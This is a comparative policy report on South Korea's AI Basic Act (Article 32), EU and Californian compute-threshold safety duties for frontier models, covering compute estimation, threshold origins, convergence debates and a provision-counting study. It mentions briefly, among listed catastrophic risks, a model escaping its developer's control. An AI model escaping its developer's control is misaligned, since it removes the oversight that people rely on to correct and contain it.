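# South Korea's safety duties for high-compute AI, compared with EU and Californian frontier rules

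## How training compute came to decide which AI laws apply

South Korea's AI Basic Act (the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust) has been in force since 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns promoting the Korean AI industry. Its safety provision, Article 32, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of any of their AI systems that took an exceptional amount of computing to train. The European Union and California have laws with comparable duties. All three laws determine which models they cover partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in Korea and California, and 10^25, a tenth as much, in the EU.

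### What training compute measures

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process consists of additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

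Developers can estimate the total before they start, with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models the formula includes only the active ones.

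Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 9.9 × 10^25, operations. That is nearly ten times the EU threshold and one per cent below the Korean and Californian threshold. Training on another trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above all three thresholds.

An estimate this close to the threshold would do little to settle whether a model reaches it, and the Korean authorities have allowed for other ways of counting compute. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the September 2025 drafts by the law firm Baker Botts, lists three methods from the accompanying guidelines: a theoretical estimate (the formula above is the simplest kind), an empirical or statistical estimate, and a reading from hardware logs.

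Several accounts of the Korean law confuse the total number of floating-point operations used in training with floating-point operations per second, a measure of machine speed also written "FLOPS". *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an overview for the Stimson Center think tank, gives the threshold as operations per second, as does Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an otherwise detailed guide for privacy lawyers. An English translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, contains the same error, though its annex correctly describes a cumulative total. A data centre that sustained 10^19 operations per second would reach a total of 10^26 in about 116 days, but performing 10^26 operations every second would require ten million such data centres.

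### Why legislators count operations

Legislators who hope to catch dangerous models early can use training compute, which developers can roughly estimate before training begins because they have to reserve and pay for the chips. A model's capabilities become clear only through testing, which happens mostly after training and sometimes after release.

Compute also gives some indication of what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's performance depends fairly predictably on the compute, data and parameters that went into it, a relationship they call scaling laws. Based on this relationship, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a compute threshold as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for closer attention. A model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer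 has to find out whether it is.

When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in September 2024, he left open whether cost and computation should trigger regulation at all, or whether the state should instead assess a system's actual risks. He then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and said governments should be ready to change the number over time, and to replace the metric itself if it stops working.

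That addition is justified because developers can raise a model's capabilities without adding much to its training compute count. One way is to reuse an existing model, such as by training a new model on an older one's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for a reduction of up to about tenfold when a developer does this. Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, so in principle a developer could get the capabilities of a 10^26 model while reporting something near 10^25. Another way is to let the model compute for longer when it answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at that stage can substitute for a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. They caution that such estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these reductions. Still, a fixed threshold will tend to miss more capable models as these techniques spread.

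### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The larger threshold, 10^26 operations, entered public law as a stopgap in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report on their models to the federal government. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The required information included the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

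By then, a California bill had already adopted the same threshold. Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, kept the compute threshold and became law. The threshold therefore remains in California law, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force.

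The EU chose a figure ten times lower and gave it a different legal function. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if a technical assessment shows that it does or the European Commission decides that it does. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend the figure as hardware and algorithms improve. The tenfold difference mattered considerably at the time. Using data from the research group Epoch AI at the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26.

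Korea openly adopted the American threshold. In its press release of 12 November 2025, the ministry explained the choice of 10^26 by citing "overseas regulatory trends", with the US standard as its example, and noted in the annex that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26. The federal order had been revoked ten months earlier, so California's law was the only American standard left. The Korean drafts published on 8 September 2025 already contained the figure, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so Korea probably did not copy it from California's statute. More likely, both governments took it from the 2023 order and the debate around it.

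### The three laws

The Korean National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare. Article 1 aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is responsible for both. Lee reports that Korean lawmakers often say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act promotes industry rather than restricting it. The official English contents list (MSIT, 2026) gives that claim some support. The duties on companies take up six of the Act's 46 articles (Articles 31 to 36), although the other 40 also include definitions, committees and penalties.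 Article 32 covers AI likely to have a wide and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The EU AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, aims to create a single market for trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of it regulates AI by use, banning some practices and setting strict rules for others, such as hiring and law enforcement. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of "general-purpose AI" to this Act. The heaviest duties in the chapter apply to models with systemic risk. This is, roughly, a risk that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale,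 with serious effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Also in 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers of the most advanced models guidance on evaluation, risk mitigation, information security and incident reporting (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

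California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the narrowest of the three. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules, lists it as the first US state law specifically on the transparency and risk management of the most advanced models. The law relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage risk and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue violators. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which in outline means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as help with a biological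 weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on an earlier comparison of the Californian and EU regimes, note that the concept has no direct counterpart in the EU Act.

These definitions of harm matter as much as the compute figures. If a very large model systematically treated job applicants of one sex worse than those of the other, the safety rules in Korea and the EU could apply, since both laws name fundamental rights. California's SB 53 would not cover this discrimination, however many people it affected, because it would not cause deaths or property damage.

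### Layers and categories in the Korean law

The 10^26 compute figure is in the Enforcement Decree of South Korea's AI Basic Act, not in the Act itself. Baker Botts describes four relevant layers of Korean legislation. The National Assembly passes the Act, which states the duty. The President issues the Decree, which fills in what the Act leaves open. Below the Decree, the ministry's notices specify what companies must document, when they must file and how they must handle incidents. The lowest layer consists of guidelines, with worked examples, checklists and forms. The guidelines are not binding, but the ministry expects them to shape practice.

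According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the President signed the Decree on 21 January 2026, one day before it and the Act took effect. The notice on safety duties was still a draft in August 2026. The threshold is therefore set in binding text, but a detail such as a filing deadline may come from a draft or from guidance, and commentators do not always make that distinction.

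The duties fall on "AI business operators". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, summarises the term as covering developers that provide AI and businesses that provide products or services using it. An operator's duties depend on which of three categories its AI belongs to.

The Act defines high-impact AI by its use, so a system built on quite a small model can qualify. The Act lists areas such as energy supply, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren, and a system used in one of them is high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Operators of high-impact AI must, among other things, manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically feasible and keep it under human supervision.

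For generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, the main duty is openness with users. They must be told in advance that they are dealing with AI and must be able to recognise its output as artificial. The strictest labelling rules apply to deepfakes, output that people could easily mistake for real.

Article 32 applies to high-performance AI. To fall in this category, a system must pass 10^26 operations in training. It must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. English-language sources use different names for these same systems. Shin & Kim write "large-scale AI", the US International Trade Administration uses "large-scale advanced AI" in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, and journalists often say "frontier AI".

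The categories can overlap. A chatbot built on a model above the threshold would be generative and might also be high-performance, and it could be high-impact too if a hospital used it to make treatment decisions. International summaries often leave out the high-performance category. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the Korean Act through its requirements for high-impact AI in critical sectors and does not mention Article 32 in that passage.

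### Was Korea first?

Korean officials see Article 32 as a landmark. On the eve of the Act's entry into force, The Korea Herald reported that South Korea was becoming the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI, as officials had said at a briefing. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, was more modest at the briefing, saying, "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world."

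The dates do not support the stronger claim.

| Law | Adopted | Safety duties for the most advanced models apply from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |

Korea was the second of the three to adopt its rules, after the EU, and the last to apply them, three weeks after California. The European Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, after the EU's duties had begun to apply. Korea also began with a grace period on fines, so the EU's delay does not change this order. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is one way of meeting duties that are legally binding.

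South Korea can be called the first country to impose safety duties on high-compute AI only in the sense that it was the first single nation to pass its own law. The EU is a union of states and California is a US state, but the EU's systemic-risk duties already applied directly in all 27 member states.

The mistake seems to come from the common view that the EU Act regulates uses of AI. The Korea Herald's report contrasts the EU, which targets AI in areas such as health care and recruitment, with Korea, which applies technical thresholds such as cumulative compute. This is a fair description of the EU's high-risk rules, but it omits the compute threshold in Article 51. MSIT knew about that threshold, having cited the EU's 10^25 figure in a press release two months earlier.

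More accurate versions of the claim also circulated that week. The Financial News editorial *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026) said that Korea would be the first to put a comprehensive AI law into full operation. The EU was still phasing in its Act, which partly supports this, but "full operation" overstates the status of a Korean law whose safety notice was still unfinished seven months later. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) put Korea second among jurisdictions with a comprehensive AI regime. That fits the order of adoption in the table, because California's law is too narrow to count as comprehensive.

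## Three views on whether Korea and Asia are following Western rules

The order in which the three laws appeared does not show how far Korea followed the EU and California, or whether the rest of Asia will. Some observers think governments and companies are converging on a single pattern of frontier rules that took shape in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento. Others think each government writes rules to suit its own industry and trade position, and that the resemblances are shallow. A third view, between these two, is that governments now regulate the same subjects in similar words but differ greatly in what they make compulsory.

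Much of the dispute is about the "Brussels effect", a term associated with the legal scholar Anu Bradford. As Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) explains it, the EU adopts ambitious product standards at home, which raises standards in other markets. Companies may find it cheaper to meet the European standard everywhere than to make two versions of a product, in which case no other government has to act. Other legislatures may also copy the European text. So Korean users could be getting models built to Western rules whatever Korean law requires, or Korea could be importing Western rules through its own legislation.

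### The case for convergence

The Korean law took its compute threshold from the United States. Its high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk category, since both depend on whether AI is used in sensitive sectors. The Korea Herald reported that the disclosure rules for generative AI also largely match the EU's, though Korea applies them more narrowly.

The special treatment of high-compute models is the most telling resemblance because it is rare. Schwab and colleagues compared how twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI and found that seventeen had a definition. Fifteen of those cover a system if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and Korea also use a measure of the model's capability, such as training compute, and let an authority designate a model as covered. Korean officials plainly knew the European version, although the two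 legislatures could have arrived at that combination separately.

Officials have also presented the safety rules as common ground. At the briefing before the Act took effect, deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man said the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) was approaching the matter "from the most basic level of global consensus". Article 32 can be read that way, since few governments would oppose its aims in principle. Kim also described the Act as a foundation for further discussion, and officials said they might extend the grace period on enforcement depending on how international standards and market conditions developed. A government that plans to adjust its law as foreign standards change will probably bring that law closer to them.

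Some of that consensus formed in Korea. In May 2024 the Korean and British governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the Korean companies Samsung Electronics and Naver, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable, how it would test whether a model was approaching them, and how it would keep the risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

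These promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Legislators then gave similar documents a legal function. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write a safety and security framework. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) places the Code after the summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and describes it as the first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into enforceable measures. Hodes (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments harden into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. If this is right, the Korean and EU laws could resemble each other without Korea having copied the EU, because legislators in both places could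 draw on the companies' own practices.

However, documents of the same type can differ in content. For example, two companies can both publish a threshold for help with biological weapons but set it at very different levels. The Seoul commitments are therefore stronger evidence that governments and companies share a method than that they share a standard.

Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, offers a way around this problem. In *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, as Schwab and colleagues summarise it, she argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout, not to the products other companies build with it. Because customising a model for each market is expensive, a developer that signs the Code will apply one set of measures and sell the same model everywhere, which makes the Code a global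 baseline for its signatories.

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model gives useful instructions for making a virus more transmissible. The Code requires the developer to reduce that risk, so it retrains the model to refuse such requests. Because it sells the retrained model in Seoul as well as Paris, Korean users benefit from a European rule even if Korea never enforces its own.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought the EU Act was especially likely to change how large American technology companies operate worldwide, although they were referring to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. They also expected the EU to produce the first and most influential working account of what trustworthy AI requires. When the EU's Code of Practice appeared, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code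 of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) applied similar reasoning to frontier models and predicted that the Code would probably move companies towards safer practices.

Iradukunda's baseline covers only developers that sign the Code, and its level depends on how strictly the European Commission's AI Office applies the Code. She considers the AI Office under-resourced and thinks companies may end up leading the Code's implementation. In that case, a single standard might still apply worldwide, but it would largely reflect what the companies were prepared to do.

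### The case for divergence

Christoph (2026) rejects the assumption that companies will find a single standard cheaper. According to Schwab and colleagues, his *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* compares the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for collecting, processing and storing data. After that, maintaining a second system with weaker privacy protection for other countries made no economic sense.

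Compliance with AI rules is easier to divide by country because a company can keep the same trained model and change only the accompanying documents, including risk assessments and customer disclosures. It can give European customers everything the EU requires and give customers elsewhere only the local minimum. Offering two levels of documentation costs little because the company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

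Christoph and Iradukunda both start from the fact that developers sell the same model in many countries, but they reach opposite conclusions because they consider different parts of compliance. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests protects users wherever they are, but MSIT can learn from a report to the AI Office only if the developer also has to send it to MSIT or chooses to publish it. Korea could therefore receive a safer model because of European law and still need its own law to find out what the developer had tested, what had gone wrong and whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

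For the models that Article 32 is meant to cover, the disagreement is narrower still. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose AI, where reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks EU requirements could shape worldwide practice there if the EU specifies them early enough. The remaining dispute is about timing and how many safeguards alter the model. Some do not, such as a separate program that screens users' requests before they reach the model, which a developer can make stricter in one country than in another. Iradukunda's argument becomes weaker as developers rely more on such safeguards.

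Christoph argues that delay also hinders a common standard. When official guidance is vague, companies build temporary compliance systems based on their own interpretations of the law, and these become costly to merge later. Korea has this problem because its notice on the Article 32 duties was still a draft in August 2026.

Few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act, whereas many copied the GDPR. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an analysis from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), named Peru as the exception and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Neither effort has got far. Brazil's bill was still before its legislature in July 2026, more than three years after it was introduced, and a Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law.

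The Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) went further, suggesting that competition over technology had reversed the Brussels effect. In the Indian policy institute's account, the EU seemed to have paused the rollout of its Act under pressure from industry and member states, and was now promoting AI through its own industrial policy, months after the United States and China had launched theirs. This evidence is less relevant to frontier rules than to the rest of the Act. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses, but its duties for models with systemic risk were already in force. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) was more moderate, accepting that many countries were moving away from hard regulation but arguing that the European rules still offered lessons worldwide.

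#### Korea's own priorities

Those who see divergence think the Korean Act's safety provision associates Korea with respected regulators while placing almost no burden on its industry. A company that breaks the safety rules first receives an order to correct the problem, and faces a fine of up to about $20,300 only if it ignores the order. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model in Korea or abroad met the conditions for the high-performance category. The Act also supports research, data infrastructure, training, start-ups and expansion overseas, The Korea Herald reported.

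The government restated its priorities in September 2026, as proposals to slow AI development were spreading. Lee (2026) reported in the Seoul Shinmun on 18 September that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, had rejected the proposals. Bae said Korea was "not in a position" to slow development and talked about taking responsibility for its speed instead. The government argued that clearer safeguards would let research and industry move faster, so the ministry was revising its guidelines on which uses of AI count as high-impact.

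Bae's statement shows what the government wants, but it does not contradict Article 32, which sets no limit on how quickly a company may build its next model. A government can try to speed up its own developers and still require the tests that the EU requires. The statement would be stronger evidence of divergence if MSIT weakened or delayed the safety duties for the sake of speed.

#### Pressure from the United States

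American trade policy gives Korea a reason to avoid strict rules for foreign technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital taxes, laws or market rules he considered discriminatory. Korea depends on exports to the United States, and its AI plans depend on American chips. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet on their trade deal, the two governments committed to ensure that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers under laws on digital services, such as those covering fees for using telecoms networks and rules for online platforms.

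AI safety duties could become a target, though they were not among the examples. Schwab and colleagues found no Korea-based company that, according to published estimates, had trained a model above 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. The frontier developers are American and Chinese. A Korean penalty under Article 32 would therefore probably fall on a foreign company, and an American company could complain that Korea had singled it out.

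The dates limit how much trade pressure can explain. The National Assembly passed the Act before Trump returned to office, and MSIT's draft decree already contained the 10^26 threshold two months before the joint fact sheet. Trade pressure could still have affected later decisions, such as the length of the grace period, though neither the fact sheet nor the officials' statements establish that it did. It may even encourage limited similarity, because American companies have less to object to if Korea asks them for little more than California already requires.

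#### Governing AI where people use it

The German policy writer Anton Leicht questions whether governments in Korea's position should regulate frontier development at all. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) discusses "middle powers", which here means advanced economies other than the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build the leading models. He urges AI safety advocates to stop concentrating on global governance and help these countries pursue their national interests.

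Schwab and colleagues set out Leicht's reasons. The EU Act, the leading attempt by middle powers to set the rules, has been repeatedly delayed, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. International agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. Earlier technology laws with effects abroad, he argues, succeeded partly because few people were paying attention, which is no longer true of AI. Countries without a frontier developer also suffer disruption from AI while receiving few of its gains. Leicht concludes that they can accomplish more by governing how companies and public bodies deploy AI. A discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, also lists help with deployment first in its summary of his argument.

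Korea has not fully followed this advice, since Article 32 is the kind of rule that Leicht thinks such countries are poorly placed to enforce. His argument supports a prediction more than a description. If he is right, Article 32 will matter little in practice, and the Korean rules on hospitals, lenders and employers will matter more. An opponent could say that a country of Korea's size has some leverage over developers because they want to sell there. Leicht's case depends on that leverage being too weak to change how developers train their models.

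### Similar subjects, unequal force

Arguments on both sides often rest on a few well-known laws. Schwab and colleagues tried a systematic count instead, and concluded in August 2026 that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". They define middle powers by their lack of a frontier developer, and include poorer countries as well as rich ones. Their sample is the EU and nineteen states and territories, including Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and Taiwan.

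#### How the researchers counted

The researchers searched for official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and applied an eight-step test to each. A text had to define general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI, or contain working rules aimed at its particular risks. Laws, bills, strategies and guidance could all qualify. This left 101 texts.

They then divided the texts into provisions, normally one for each section, and recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. A law that requires developers to test models and a guideline that recommends it would appear as a binding and a non-binding provision on the same subject. Where a completed search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded an absence. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences.

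The provisions fell into four areas:

- assessment of systemic risk, meaning risk to a whole sector or society;
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them;
- prohibitions, and monitoring for serious incidents;
- reporting of serious incidents after they happen.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, and eleven had provisions in all four, so the rules have converged in form. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law in force. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the 85, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

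#### What the count found

The provisions lack force in different ways in each area. In risk assessment, 46 per cent of them place the duty on a public authority, so the state studies the risks and the developer does not have to. Fewer than a quarter require whoever makes the assessment to share it with a named authority. Only the EU and Korea have binding, economy-wide duties in force for the companies that provide the AI.

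The researchers found 136 provisions on AI evaluation, only six of them in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment, while thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Most of the texts that require a safety test do not name a benchmark or define failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

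Most of the prohibitions (90) ban a use of AI, while 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. The difference matters for frontier rules because an authority can test for a dangerous capability before release, but usually has to wait for a forbidden use to occur. More than half of the prohibitions include no way to detect a breach.

Incident reporting has the largest gaps. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no binding duty to report serious incidents was in force for providers of general-purpose AI. MSIT's draft notice on high-performance AI was out for consultation at the time, and the researchers acknowledged that it might close part of the gap in Korea.

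The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that this pattern arises because governments tend to place duties on organisations they can already reach. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in their data existed before they received any role in AI. A financial regulator, for example, can quickly instruct banks because it already supervises them, but it has no such relationship with a company training a model abroad.

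#### How the study treats Korea

Korea fits the general pattern poorly. It has 16 provisions, eight of them binding, and the researchers call it the regional outlier in Asia. Japan, Singapore and India rely mainly on guidance, tools and state-run evaluations. According to the study, Korea's approach differs from the voluntary tools of Japan and Singapore as much as either differs from the EU's. The researchers also describe Korea as the only jurisdiction in the sample to have legislated, on its own initiative, a binding sequence from a definition and a compute threshold to assessment and evaluation duties.

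Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. In the summary of their results, they state that none does. In their chapter on evaluation, however, they list two binding duties that reach the company that built the model: Article 55(1)(a) of the EU Act, which requires adversarial testing, and Article 30 of the Korean Act.

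Article 30 is weak evidence for a Korean evaluation duty. It covers support for verifying and certifying AI. Under it, companies that develop or provide high-impact AI should try to obtain certification in advance, but they can meet this duty without obtaining it. The duty also depends on how people use the AI, regardless of its training compute.

Article 32 is the more natural place to look, but the study does not discuss it by name. Its content fits the researchers' category of risk assessment, in which they record five binding Korean provisions. They count a provision as evaluation only if it directs someone to measure or check something and identifies what that is. Article 32 prescribes no particular test, so on a strict reading it is a binding duty to assess risk, and the claim about evaluation holds. In practice, though, a company can hardly assess the risks of a frontier model without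 testing it. Citing the study as evidence that Korea imposes no binding duties on developers would misread it.

#### What the count can and cannot settle

The sample excludes the United States and China. The researchers used California's 10^26 threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, but they did not code SB 53 itself. We therefore cannot use their figures to determine whether Korea's rules are closer to California's than to the EU's, or whether a resemblance between two Asian texts came from Washington, Beijing or Brussels.

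The researchers built their categories partly from the EU Act, so its high score reflects this choice as well as the strength of the law. They acknowledge this and lowered the standard for systemic risk to make the comparison fairer.

Counting provisions by section also distorts the comparison, because a legislature can put the same obligation in one long section or several short ones. The study records five binding provisions on risk assessment for Korea and one for the EU, but this does not mean the Korean duty is five times as strong.

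The paper is also a working draft, and some details still need checking. Its summary table lists Taiwan as having provisions on evaluation, but according to the text it has none. No one on the team had a strong working knowledge of Korean, so they relied on outside experts and on AI-assisted translation, which they checked by translating passages back.

A deeper objection is that a rule's legal status may not show how strongly it affects companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it is not legally binding. Expert reviewers made a similar point about the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, since a bank that ignores its guidance may lose its licence. The 22 per cent figure measures legal form, so the proportion of rules that companies feel obliged to follow could be considerably higher. The figure could also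 overstate the rules' effect, because a binding duty with a small penalty may change very little.

### Questions that divide the three views

All three views can explain a shared compute threshold, so it can't show which view is right. The views lead to different expectations about six other features of the rules.

| Question | If rules are converging | If rules are diverging | If form is shared but force is not |
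|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** which models and developers fall under the laws? | Mostly the same ones | Different ones, reflecting national priorities | Similar definitions, but some laws cover few models in practice |
| **Content of duties:** what must a developer do about risk? | The same safety work satisfies all three laws | Each law requires different work or separate documents | All three laws require risk management, but some leave the standard to the developer |
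| **Reporting:** whom must a developer tell about an incident, and when? | Similar events lead to reports within similar periods | Triggers and deadlines differ substantially | Reporting rules exist, but some lack a firm deadline or a binding text |
| **Local presence:** must a foreign developer appoint someone in the country? | Comparable duties apply in each market | Korea sets its own terms for foreign companies | A representative exists on paper but gives the authority little leverage |
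| **Enforcement:** what happens to a developer that does not comply? | Authorities have comparable powers and penalties | Each government fits its penalties to its industrial and trade interests | Similar duties carry very unequal penalties |
| **Regional uptake:** what have other Asian governments adopted? | Binding duties for the most capable models | National systems with little in common | Guidance on the same subjects, with few binding duties for developers |

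## Which models and developers each law covers

A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations passes the compute threshold in Korea, the EU and California. In California, this is enough to give the developer some duties, with more if its revenue is high. In the EU, the developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. In Korea, the safety duties apply only if the model also meets two other conditions, and in January 2026 the government said it believed no model in the world met all three.

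### Korea's three conditions

Article 32 itself mentions only training compute. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, an analysis from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, summarises it as a duty on companies that develop or provide an AI system trained above a level set by presidential decree. The Enforcement Decree supplied the figure and added two conditions. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing to MSIT from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists all three. An AI falls under Article 32 only if:

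- its training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
- its developer built it, and runs it, with the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Some English summaries, including those by Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration, mention only fundamental rights in the last condition. This probably makes little difference, since an AI that endangers lives also threatens a fundamental right.

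The two added conditions became harder to change during drafting. According to an article on the legal directory Chambers, the September 2025 draft of the Decree required a system to reach 10^26 operations and also meet criteria that the minister would publish separately. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a Korean law firm's summary of the accompanying drafts, shows that the ministry had already chosen advanced technology and broad impact as those criteria. The final Decree includes them in Article 24, so MSIT cannot drop them by rewriting a notice; the government has to amend the Decree. The government amended the Decree in July 2026, but the summary in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) covers public procurement and support for start-ups and vulnerable groups, and does not mention the compute threshold.

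Both added conditions leave a lot to judgement. The condition on technology specifies no benchmark, ranking or date. If "most advanced" means close to the best models available at the time, a model could leave the category because its competitors improved. If a developer released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in January and better models overtook it by December, the developer could argue that Article 32 no longer applied, even though the model was still on sale and no less dangerous.

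The developer also has to make the first judgement about whether Article 32 covers its system. The Act lets a company ask MSIT to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact AI, a separate category based on use, but Article 32 has no such procedure. MSIT's help desk does answer questions about which duties apply.

According to BSA, MSIT's Draft Notice on carrying out Article 32 places duties only on the developer of a qualifying AI and on any AI business operator that turns an AI into a qualifying one through a "substantial modification". A hospital that connected its appointment service to an unmodified frontier model would have no Article 32 duties under this draft.

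South Korea's Act may not cover companies that keep their models in-house. According to Shin & Kim, the Act defines a developer as someone who "develops and provides AI". A company that trained a very large model and used it only for its own research has arguably not provided it to anyone. California's SB 53 is clearer, since a company can become a frontier developer when it starts training the model.

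### The European and Californian tests

A developer can contest the EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The developer can include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. For example, it might show that it trained the model on poor data and that the model performs no better than much smaller ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

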